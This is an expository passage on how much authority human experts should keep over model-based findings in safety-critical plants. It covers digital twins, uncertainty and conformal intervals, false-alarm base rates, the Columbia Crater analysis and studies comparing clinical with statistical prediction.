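# Human expert authority over model-based findings in safety-critical industrial decisions

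## What is a model-based finding, and who decides what to do about it?

Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear power stations run largely on automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, controllers keep those values near their targets, and people supervise and step in when something goes wrong. Many plants now add computer models that detect faults, predict wear and recommend actions. Some of these models use physical equations and some learn from past data. A qualified person usually has the final authority to accept, reject or defer the model's recommendations, and is responsible for the result. This authority matters most in safety-critical decisions, where a wrong choice can injure people, release dangerous material or destroy equipment.

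### From a sensor reading to a valve

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe a model they built to help operators in a simulated control room deal with falling pressure in a storage tank. The tank is in a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump draws liquid out of the tank, and nitrogen gas flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure falls and the tank can collapse inward.

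It starts with a reading. In automatic mode the nitrogen normally flows at about 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. Suppose the meter shows far less while the controller is still in automatic mode. Those two observations do not fit together, and the model has a measure of the misfit. It multiplies the separate probabilities of the observations, ε₁ to εₙ, and divides by the probability of seeing them all at once:

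conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × P(ε₂) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε) ]

A positive value means the observations occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated, which points to a fault. The model then tests possible faults by adding them to the observations. If adding "the control valve has failed" makes the value negative, that fault accounts for the conflict.

The model then forecasts the nitrogen pressure. At a fixed temperature, the pressure depends on the nitrogen's mass divided by the volume it fills. The model estimates both for one minute ahead, uses those estimates to calculate the following minute, and repeats this step until it reaches ten minutes ahead. An operator can then learn that the pressure will drop below its limit in ten minutes while the gauge still shows an acceptable reading.

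The failed valve and the coming loss of pressure are both findings. A finding describes the plant's present or future state, as determined by a model, without proposing an action. A recommendation is an action that a system proposes based on its findings. Here, the system recommended switching off automatic mode and manually setting the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), narrowed that range to a single value, 5.6. The system passes on such a value only if it lies inside the first model's range.

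The operator then decides whether to follow the advice, choose a different flow, or wait and check other instruments first. Nothing in the tank changes until the operator moves the set point, the target value that the nitrogen controller works towards. Decision authority is the recognised power to accept, reject or defer a recommendation, together with responsibility for the outcome. It belongs to an expert, a person qualified for the decision at hand.

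These steps are distinct, even though the whole sequence can take less than a minute. In another scenario that Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran, the main nitrogen supply failed. The first symptom was the same low flow in automatic mode, so the first finding was again a failed control valve. That finding was reasonable given the evidence, but it was wrong. Ten seconds later the problem had not gone away, and the finding changed to a failure of the main supply. The system then recommended switching to the backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and slowing the pump in the meantime. In a third scenario, nobody could fix the fault from the control room, and the system recommended calling the supervisor, who sends a field operator to the equipment.

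### Models, shadows and twins

Mietkiewicz and colleagues call their software a decision support system. Others might call it a digital twin, a term that some authors apply to any digital model. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, tried to bring order to the vocabulary by asking how closely the computer model and the physical object are connected. The distinction that later reviewers took from them turns on which way data flow without anybody's help:

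- In a digital model, people carry data across by hand in both directions.
- In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the plant to the model, but nothing flows back unless a person acts.
- In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so a change in the model can change the plant.

By this test, the tank system is a digital shadow that also makes a recommendation. The classification does not depend on update speed. *Decision Support Within Digital Twins in Manufacturing Ecosystems* (Gálvez del Postigo Gallego, Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues, 2025) accepts updates every few minutes or even hours, provided that the exchange is automatic and suits the process.

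The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine use a looser definition that emphasises decisions. They define a digital twin as a computer model of a particular plant or component that takes in the plant's data, predicts its behaviour and informs decisions about it. A person can then be the link back to the plant, which makes this definition more useful where experts hold the authority. Even under this definition, a display in front of a pilot is not yet a twin, as *Digital Twins Need Feedback* (2026) points out. Somebody or something has to act on the prediction, and the model has to take in the effects of that action.

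Very few digital twins in the research literature act on the plant themselves. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Kreuzer and colleagues in which fewer than 10% of studies demonstrated feedback from the virtual model to the physical system. The review covered 149 studies that combine artificial intelligence with a digital twin, so it counts research papers, not installed systems. The twins in the other 90% or so may not have been advising an operator either. Kreuzer and colleagues also found that only a small portion of the studies used real-time data from a physical system, so many of these twins had no live connection to a plant in either direction.

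The review by Gálvez del Postigo Gallego and colleagues gives better evidence about who acts, because it looked specifically at how manufacturing twins feed back into production. Mostly, the twins produced information and recommendations, and people made the final decisions and carried them out. There were exceptions, such as a proposed design in which a twin of a milling machine simulates the path of the cutting tool and sends corrections straight to the machine's controller. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) similarly reports that most twins already in use still need experts to validate changes to the model and settle unusual cases. This evidence comes from manufacturing in general, and it would be surprising if nuclear plants had gone further in letting twins act on their own.

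### Where the model sits in the plant

The same software can be harmless in one part of a plant and dangerous in another. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, maps where a nuclear plant might use artificial intelligence and asks who the user is in each place. The map centres on the control loop, which consists of the human and automatic functions that directly change the plant's state in real time. Operators are part of this loop because their actions at the panels change the plant just as an automatic controller does.

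The innermost layer consists of ordinary automatic controllers. A controller might compare the water level in a tank with its target and adjust a valve many times a minute, without anyone approving each move. The engineers who design and test the controller make the expert decisions in advance. Bye mentions a chemical-industry test in which a machine-learning model successfully controlled a tank level that a conventional controller could not handle. Before a nuclear plant used a similar model, Bye would want it confined to one job, with few enough inputs and outputs for engineers to test it thoroughly, and would want other equipment to limit the damage if it failed.

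That other equipment is the safety system, which is separate from the ordinary controllers. When a measurement crosses a set limit, it brings the plant to a safe state without waiting for a person, as in the emergency shutdown of a reactor. Experts again decide beforehand, when they choose the limit and the response. Designers protect these systems by using different kinds of equipment for the same task, keeping analogue backups and checking the logic with mathematical methods. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even conventional digital electronics in safety systems, and Bye does not think these systems are ready for artificial intelligence. A plant might still use a learned model elsewhere, as long as the argument that the plant is safe relies on the traditional equipment.

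In the control room, the expert is a licensed operator who has to decide while the plant is running. A disturbance can set off so many alarms at once that operators struggle to see what matters. A model could filter those alarms, diagnose the fault, or guide the operator through a procedure. Bye also shows a route that bypasses the control room, in which software acts on the plant directly and operators can interrupt it. Bye expects normal industrial plants to still need some human oversight.

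The people who look after the equipment over weeks and years work outside the control loop. System engineers use models to judge when a pump or an instrument needs attention. Certified inspection analysts look for cracks and other damage, and integrity engineers judge whether a damaged component can stay in service. Other engineers study reports of past events, which language models now help them search and sort. All of them usually have more time than an operator to question a finding. Their mistakes can still affect operators, because a fault that maintenance staff introduce may stay hidden until an operator depends on the equipment.

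The boundary can also move without anyone rewriting the software. If a plant connects its search tool for past events to a system that advises operators live, the tool enters the control loop. Bye argues that the plant should then treat it like anything else that advises operators in the control room. The same goes for a remote centre whose specialists can alter the process online.

An accident at an air separation plant, which splits air into its component gases, shows how the inner layers can fail together. According to *Shadow operator* (2023), the plant used an algorithm to change the production load automatically, which saved money and reduced the operators' workload. The algorithm worked well most of the time, but on one occasion its decisions led to a serious nitrogen blockage, an upset in the separation process. The operators on duty did not understand early on that the algorithm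 was behaving abnormally, and they took over only after the indicator for nitrogen blockage had dropped to 97% and set off an alarm. They had the power to stop the algorithm and eventually used it, but they lacked situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. Bye asks more generally whether there can be human oversight without human insight.

### Which part of the decision belongs to the software

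So far the decision has looked like a single step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that leads to an action into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different degree:

1. Acquiring information. In the tank example, sensors collect the flow and pressure readings.
2. Analysing it. The model identifies the failed valve and forecasts the pressure.
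3. Selecting a decision. Someone or something settles on manual control and a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour.
4. Carrying it out. The set point changes and the valve moves.

A common proposal for safety-critical work is to automate the first two stages heavily and leave the third to a person. The fourth matters less, since a motor can turn the valve once the operator has chosen. The proposal is appealing because computers can watch hundreds of signals without tiring, while choosing what to do involves weighing harms that somebody will have to answer for. Machines do make some choices entirely on their own, as the safety system does, but engineers have worked out those choices beforehand.

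The trouble is that the line between analysis and decision is hard to hold. The tank model again shows why. To compare possible actions, it attaches a cost to each bad outcome, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues give about 1 million US dollars as an estimate for a tank explosion. For each action it multiplies the value of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the observations, and adds up the results:

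EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

Here a is an action, h an outcome, U the value of that outcome (negative if it is a loss) and ε the observations. The recommendation is the action with the highest total.

Suppose, for example, that leaving the controller alone carries a 1% chance of losing the tank, while stepping in removes the risk but costs $5,000 in disrupted production. If someone has valued the loss of the tank at $1 million, the expected loss from waiting is $10,000, so the system recommends stepping in. If they had entered $300,000 instead, the expected loss would be $3,000, and the system would recommend leaving the controller alone. Since the sensor readings, forecast and probability are the same in both cases, whoever entered the tank's value made part of the operator's decision long before the shift began.

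Ranked lists and alarms have the same problem. A ranked list puts one option at the top according to some rule about what matters. Somebody at the air separation plant had chosen 97% as the value at which the alarm would alert the operators, and with a higher threshold they would have been alerted sooner, perhaps with more false alarms. The operator may never see these earlier choices. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it, gives those choices even more influence.

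One response is to offer people several options, where a conventional system would give them one recommendation to accept or refuse. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that gives control room staff at an electricity transmission operator evidence for and against a range of options. This leaves much more of the third stage to the staff, although the software still selects which options they see.

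People may not work in stages at all. In a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The formaldehyde plant offers a small example, because the operator there had to act to find out what was wrong. When a temperature control failed, the operator first followed the advice to switch to manual and change the flow of cooling water. This made no difference, and it then became clear that the fault needed someone at the equipment.

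## When is a model's output good enough to act on as evidence?

In one of the tank scenarios, the first finding was wrong for ten seconds even though it fitted the readings. An operator can work with a model that is sometimes wrong if its error rate is known. A finding is evidence of a fault if it appears more often when the fault is present than when it is absent, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the action. Weak evidence can justify sending a technician to look at a valve, but dismissing a warning about a reactor requires much stronger evidence.

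### How a twin reaches a finding

A digital twin needs a model of how the plant should behave. Some twins use physical equations, such as the balance of heat entering and leaving a vessel. Others use a surrogate, a faster model that engineers train on simulations or plant data to imitate a slower calculation. Chen and colleagues distinguish three sources of ignorance in such models. The equations may have the right form but contain a wrong number, such as an outdated heat-transfer coefficient. They may leave out some of the physics. Or engineers may have trained a surrogate on too few examples of the current operating conditions. Engineers often cannot tell from operating data which of these problems they have. If they adjust a coefficient to make up for missing physics, the model may fit today's readings but fail when conditions change.

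The twin must next work out what state the plant is in, because sensors measure only part of it. Chen and colleagues describe a model that infers temperatures throughout an electrical cable joint, including places where no sensor fits, from the current, the air temperature and the heat-transfer conditions. A common method for this step, which engineers call state estimation, is the Kalman filter. It predicts the state, compares the reading it expects with the actual one, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

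new estimate = prediction + K × (actual reading − expected reading)

The gain K depends on how noisy the engineers believe the model and the sensors are. Underestimating a sensor's noise makes the estimate follow that noise, while overestimating it makes the estimate lag behind real changes.

The twin then subtracts the predicted values from the measured ones, and most fault findings begin with this difference, called the residual. *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) passes the measured values, predictions and residuals to a classifier, which decides whether there is a fault and what kind it is. A large residual shows only that the prediction and the measurement differ; the fault may be in the plant, the sensor or the twin's model. The paper lists four sensor faults: a sudden spike, a slowly growing bias, a reading that freezes, and old readings that replace current ones. The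 last two can be hard to spot because the readings may still look normal, as when a gauge freezes at a normal value.

In the last step, someone sets a threshold for the residual. As with the alarm at the air separation plant, a more sensitive setting tends to bring more false alarms. Errors from all the earlier steps combine at this point, and Chen and colleagues warn that good results for the individual parts do not guarantee the performance of the whole.

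### Noise and ignorance

Some of the uncertainty in a finding comes from the process itself, because raw materials vary, the weather changes and instruments are noisy. More study can't remove this variation, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough about the plant or the model, and more information can reduce it. The distinction matters to an expert because another measurement may resolve epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty calls for a safety margin.

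Uncertainty about the same quantity can be either ignorance or noise. In an example from Chen and colleagues, uncertainty about a material property is ignorance if the property has a fixed but unknown value in a single component, and noise if the property varies between components and the model has to cover them all.

Many systems estimate uncertainty by training several versions of a model and measuring how far their predictions differ. This mainly measures uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, and the result depends on choices such as the model's design. The versions can also agree and all be wrong. Other methods estimate the spread of the data directly. Adding the two estimates does not, in general, give a reliable range.

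An expert needs a model to be calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a model gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the true values should fall inside them. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (Kim and Yang, 2026) describes a model that fell short of this. Radiation creates tiny voids in reactor steel, which make the metal swell and become brittle. Kim and Yang trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on measurements of this swelling from published experiments. When they used the disagreement between the trees to form 80% intervals, the intervals contained only 68.75% of the test measurements, so an engineer relying on them would have underestimated the uncertainty about the steel's condition.

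### Intervals with a stated coverage

Kim and Yang corrected this with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how wide its intervals should be. They first set aside some measurements that the model had not trained on. For each one they calculated the size of the error, |actual value − predicted value|. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* gives the exact rule for choosing a cut-off from such errors. With n errors in order of size and an acceptable miss rate α, the cut-off q is the k-th smallest error, where

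k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The interval for a new case runs from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q, and

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are 31 past errors and the target is 80%. Then k is 32 × 0.8 = 25.6, which rounds up to 26, so the 26th smallest error sets the width of the interval. If the new case is just like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 32 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the smallest 26 is 26/32, or about 81%. This method doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the model is any good, but a poor model will get wide intervals.

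Kim and Yang applied the method to the logarithm of the swelling, so that the intervals widen as the predicted swelling grows. Coverage rose to 84.38%, but the average interval also widened, from 2.93 to 6.86 percentage points of swelling. Their data set had only 311 samples, which left about 32 for the test. The number of correct intervals therefore rose from 22 to 27, and a different random split might have given a noticeably different result.

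Two limits of the method matter for safety. First, coverage is an average over all cases, so intervals can meet their target overall but miss more often where the danger is greatest. Kim and Yang's model made its largest errors on heavily swollen samples. For one steel, it predicted 22.6% swelling when the measured value was 38.2%. Second, high coverage requires many past cases. With 31 errors and a target of 99%, k is 32, but there is no 32nd error. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past cases, and an interval that misses only once in a million needs at least 999,999.

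The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means the old cases and the new one must be so alike that their order makes no difference. Kim and Yang met this assumption by splitting one data set at random. The assumption can easily fail in a working plant, because catalysts age, pipes foul and suppliers change.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) examines models that estimate the risk of chronic kidney disease. Their predictions were meant to include the correct answer for 90% of patients, but on patients from a different data set, this coverage fell to between 22% and 25%. Two of the models still gave almost every patient a single definite answer, which was wrong for roughly three quarters of them.

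Engineers can partly correct a model's error margins when conditions change. If only the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. If the plant is changing gradually, they can give more weight to recent errors, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. Both methods need suitable data. Acting on the error margins can also make them less reliable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem for groups of automated controllers. Once the controllers change their behaviour in response to the margins, past errors may no longer represent new ones. The same could happen in a plant if operators run equipment closer to its limits because a model's error margins are narrow.

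### Checking the model after installation

Drift is a change in the plant or its data that makes a model less accurate than when engineers tested it. The inputs can change, as when a plant starts processing a heavier crude oil. Inputs that look the same can also start to lead to a different result, as when deposits inside a heat exchanger reduce the heat that passes through it. This second kind of drift is easier to miss because every reading can still look normal.

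Chen and colleagues describe two main ways to detect drift. One is to monitor the model's errors. A cumulative sum test, for example, adds up small deviations until a persistent one crosses a limit. This takes little computation, but it detects drift only after the model has become less accurate. The other is to compare incoming data with a reference period, which can give an earlier warning but takes a lot of computation when there are many sensors.

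Drift detectors can show an expert that the data have changed, but not how much the change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight. The loss of coverage, which is the share of true outcomes that fall within the model's prediction sets, ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the detectors' readings were almost unrelated to the size of the loss. A drift alarm is a reason to check the model again, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

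Continual validation usually means feeding the plant's recent control actions into the digital twin and comparing the results with what the sensors recorded. This is harder than testing before installation. The true answer may arrive late, since someone must inspect a part to confirm a predicted crack. A plant in steady operation also runs under only a narrow range of conditions, so months of good agreement may show very little about how the model will perform in an upset, when operators most need it.

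Retraining alone does not show that a model's output is good enough to act on. Chen and colleagues found that some systems put a retrained model straight into service on the assumption that it had improved. They describe a safer arrangement in which one copy of the model stays in service while engineers update another, and the updated copy takes over only after it passes a test on new plant data.

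### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with accurate, stable error rates can mislead people when faults are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The model detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
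| Fault present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real. Someone who reads "95% detection" as meaning that an alarm is 95% likely to be a fault overestimates that probability by a factor of about 20.

A second, independent check with the same error rates helps a great deal. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and repeat about 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so about 69% of the alarms that both checks raise would be real. The checks are independent only if an error in the first doesn't make the same error in the second more likely. If both models read the same faulty sensor, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, leaving the share of alarms that are real at 4.5%.

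Even partial overlap between two models' errors removes much of the value of their agreement. Suppose a quarter of the first model's false alarms come from a bad sensor that both models read, and the second model repeats all of those. Both models then raise about 500 of the same false alarms because of the sensor and another 30 by chance. The probability that a double alarm is real falls from 69% to about 15%.

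An alarm that is probably false can still justify action when the action is cheap and the danger is serious. A 4.5% alarm has raised the probability of a fault 45-fold. If the fault would destroy a $1 million tank, the expected loss is $45,000, nine times the $5,000 that stepping in cost in the tank example. But people who have to deal with twenty false alarms for each real one may begin to dismiss them all.

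An expert should start by asking how often this fault occurs in plants like this one, and how often the model raises false alarms under present conditions. These rates also matter in ultrasonic flaw detection, since most of the metal that analysts examine is sound. If a second finding is offered as confirmation, the expert should ask which sensors, training data and assumptions it shares with the first. Two models from different companies may rely on the same thermocouple. A field operator's reading from a portable gauge may be less sophisticated than either model's output, but it provides better confirmation.

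### Columbia and the Crater model

A model's error rates are useful only within its validated range, meaning the conditions under which engineers have tested it and found it accurate enough. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen to a finding from outside that range. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers had film of the strike but could not see the damage.

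The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes how Boeing analysts turned to Crater, a formula for the depth to which debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the strength and density of the tile. The constant comes from experiments. A user can enter any diameter, and if the ratio of length to diameter stays the same, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth.

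The experiments had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. The formula, called Crater, had an upper limit of 2 inches for the diameter, and the analysts entered 6. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it for this strike, but did not consult the more experienced team in California.

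The Crater model predicted damage more than three inches deep in places where the shuttle's tile was less than two inches thick, according to *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2003). Taken at face value, this meant that hot gas could reach the aluminium underneath during re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small debris and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

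The second reason had some physical basis, although nobody knew whether the layer would stop a piece of foam that large. The first was a mistake, because Crater's tendency to overstate damage had been found in tests and applied only to debris of the size tested. The board concluded that the formula's precision was unknown outside its limits. The engineers had recognised that they were far outside the validated range, yet they relied on a correction from inside it that made the predicted damage seem less serious.

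The team made a similar judgement about the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. Another formula, calibrated with ice, indicated that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had foam striking a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate, and did no further analysis of the panels. According to the board's summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the foam had breached the leading edge. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and its seven crew members died.

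Crater's alarming result concerned the tiles, but the fatal hole was in a panel, so engineers did not overrule a finding of the fatal damage. Neither the result nor a correction based on small debris could establish whether the tiles had held. The sensible conclusion was that the damage might be very bad, that nobody knew how bad, and that someone should inspect it.

The engineers who did the analysis asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which would have been evidence independent of Crater. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, wrote that without better images it would be very difficult "to even bound the problem". Managers cancelled the military's preparations to take pictures within 90 minutes of the request. The chair of the mission management team asked several people whether there was a "requirement" for images, but did not ask the engineers analysing the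 strike.

The uncertainty then disappeared from the finding as it moved up the organisation. At a briefing on 24 January, the engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater was being used far outside its test data. An hour later, a manager gave the mission management team an oral summary that mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris but not Crater's limits. The discussion settled on tile repairs after landing, and the official minutes omitted the foam strike. Some managers also believed that the crew could do nothing about serious damage, although Rocha had listed ways to change the re-entry. It is uncertain whether any of them would have saved the crew, but that uncertainty was a poor reason not to investigate.

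### Findings from language models

Crater at least produced a number that engineers could compare with its test limits. A language model can produce a whole explanation of which part failed, why, and what fixed it last time. The explanation may be correct, but its fluency is no evidence of that. The model can cite a maintenance record that does not exist to support a diagnosis, in the same confident prose it uses for a real one. Bye argues that engineers can treat an ordinary machine-learning model much like other software because they can check, to some extent, that it gives the same output for the same input. In Bye's view, operators can never trust a language model completely because it tends to invent things.

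Some recent designs try to limit this by giving the language model evidence from the plant. In Hasan and colleagues' system, the twin and the classifier, rather than the language model, decide from raw sensor data whether there is a fault. They record the time, the measured and predicted values, the residuals and the type of fault. Several copies of the language model then share the work. One diagnoses the cause, one finds similar past events, one proposes a remedy, and a supervisor combines their answers. They draw on a small reference collection that people have reviewed, which lists ageing and a calibration shift, for instance, as possible causes of a slowly growing sensor bias. Chen and colleagues describe a related design for a crane in a steel plant, which matches vibration, temperature and electrical signals with records of past fault investigations.

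This makes an explanation easier to check. If it gives a residual of four degrees, an operator or a simple program can look up the figure. But the diagnosis can be wrong even when the figure is correct. If the classifier mistakes a real temperature rise for a failing sensor, the language model may write a convincing account of the sensor failure that cites genuine past examples. The account is also based on the same readings as the original finding, so it is not the independent check that would raise 4.5% to 69%.

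The evidence for such designs still comes from conditions unlike those in a control room. Hasan and colleagues report better diagnoses when several copies of a model divide the work than when one does everything. They tested the system by adding artificial faults to temperature, dew point and humidity readings from a weather data set. A chemical plant has far more sensors, and its faults interact.

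### From 94% to one in a million

Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that a developer might quote for an AI system with the failure rates of around one in a million required in nuclear control. An accuracy of 94% means 60,000 wrong answers in every million. The comparison is rough because one figure measures answers to questions and the other measures equipment failures, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

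A higher score would not be enough on its own either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions, and documented evidence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a detector that finds 99.9999% of people on a railway track, a figure that holds only for the environment in which the railway expects to use the detector. Engineers would also need about three million independent, realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, and drift could make the result out of date before they finished.

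In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They stated that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also thought most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety.

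Engineers can measure how often hardware fails at random, but for ordinary software they mostly rely on increasingly strict development methods, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains. Those methods assume that someone can specify what the software should do and follow how it does it. Both are difficult with a learned model.

Researchers have since calculated failure probabilities for particular AI components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does so for a component that detects signs in images. It treats each missed sign as a random event with a fixed probability, and combines the results from several images. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector is right 94% of the time and that the system fails only if it misses the same sign in five images. If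 the misses are independent, the probability of failure is 0.06 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.8 in a million, which would meet the nuclear figure. If every miss has a cause that affects all five images, such as glare hiding the sign, the probability is still 6%. The paper takes this kind of consistent failure as its worst case.

The 2024 statement is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can calculate such a probability. It still holds for a plant in practice, because regulators have no generally accepted method that would let an operator rely on the number. The safety consultancy Adelard, in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, still finds limits to what testing can achieve and recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component itself. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR accepts that there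 may be no recognised consensus on how to assure these systems and notes that few are in operation at nuclear sites. However, after studying two proposed image-analysis systems with industry, ONR found no fundamental reason why they could not fit within existing UK rules.

For now, the three regulators, like Bye, expect that much of the reliability may have to come from the equipment around the AI.

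## Do experts who can overrule a model decide better than the model alone?

Plants rely on both people and equipment to catch a model's mistakes. An expert can override the model by deciding to act against its recommendation. This sometimes corrects an error and sometimes introduces one, so the right to override improves decisions only if the corrections outweigh the new mistakes.

Suppose a share e of the model's recommendations are wrong. The expert overrides a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. If every mistake counts equally, the expert does better than the model alone only if

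c × e > f × (1 − e)

If a model is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An expert who catches half of those prevents 25 mistakes, but cancels that gain by also overriding 25 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 2.6%. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same expert cancels the gain by overriding only about 0.5% of the correct ones. As models improve, experts have to be more selective about overriding them.

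### The case for the expert

The argument for giving the expert the final word rests partly on the premise that the expert knows things the model does not. An operator may have smelled solvent near a pump, or heard from a contractor that a valve is sticking. Some people use such knowledge well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which a subset did better than an algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers trained a model on the additional information that judges had, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the other judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges may have been better at identifying which information mattered, though the sample is small.

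Models that read text and images weaken the premise that experts know things the model doesn't. In 2026 a plant can give a model its shift logs, procedures and photographs, so the model can also use a written note about a sticking valve. The plant would still have to test whether the model can tell which of a thousand log entries matters. The model also lacks anything that nobody recorded, such as the smell of solvent, but the expert could type that in for the model to consider. Private knowledge is therefore a good reason for the expert to contribute to the decision, but a further argument is needed to show that the expert should make it.

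Experts may also recognise a situation unlike anything in the model's training data. An operator who knows that the unit has a new catalyst has reason to distrust a model trained on data from the old one. This argument is weaker for models with very broad training, whose data may include reports of similar failures at other plants, but those reports do not make a model's numbers accurate for this plant. Experts can also recognise an unfamiliar situation and still misjudge it. The engineers who studied the foam strike on Columbia knew they were far outside the tested range of their formula, but misjudged what that implied.

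The third premise concerns unwritten aims. The value someone assigns to a tank can reverse a recommendation, and no list of such values is complete. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected for something an algorithm left out. According to research cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the algorithm alone would have selected Black and white children for investigation at rates 20% apart, and workers who used their own judgement narrowed the gap to 9%. A language model can infer many unwritten aims from procedures and past decisions, so this premise is weakening too. Relying on unwritten aims also has a drawback, because they are hard to challenge and often include the wish to keep a plant running.

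The last premise is that an expert is accountable. Better models do not weaken this premise, but it is not about accuracy and does not settle who should decide each case. For example, the engineers who choose the limit for an emergency shutdown are accountable for that choice, although none of them is present when the safety system acts.

### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgements with predictions from fixed formulas, which combine the information about a person in the same way every time. He found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as whether a patient would improve or a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

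Some psychologists objected to the whole approach. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. An engineer might say the same about a pump with its own history. Allport was right that group membership does not determine the outcome of an individual case. But if experts can see what makes each case different, their predictions should be right more often than the formula's, and researchers can test this by counting the correct predictions of each.

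*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The results were close in the rest. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the information included an interview, where they would expect to learn what the formula misses. This counts against the premise that experts' private knowledge lets them improve on a formula.

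One reason is that people, unlike a formula, may judge the same case differently on different days. They also give weight to vivid details that predict little.

These studies mostly compare a person with a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov that is closer to an override. A statistical rule correctly identified 83% of cases of progressive brain dysfunction, while experienced clinicians working from the same test results identified 58%. Other experienced clinicians, who also saw the rule's answer, identified 75%. The rule helped them, but they would have done better to follow it every time.

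### The broken leg

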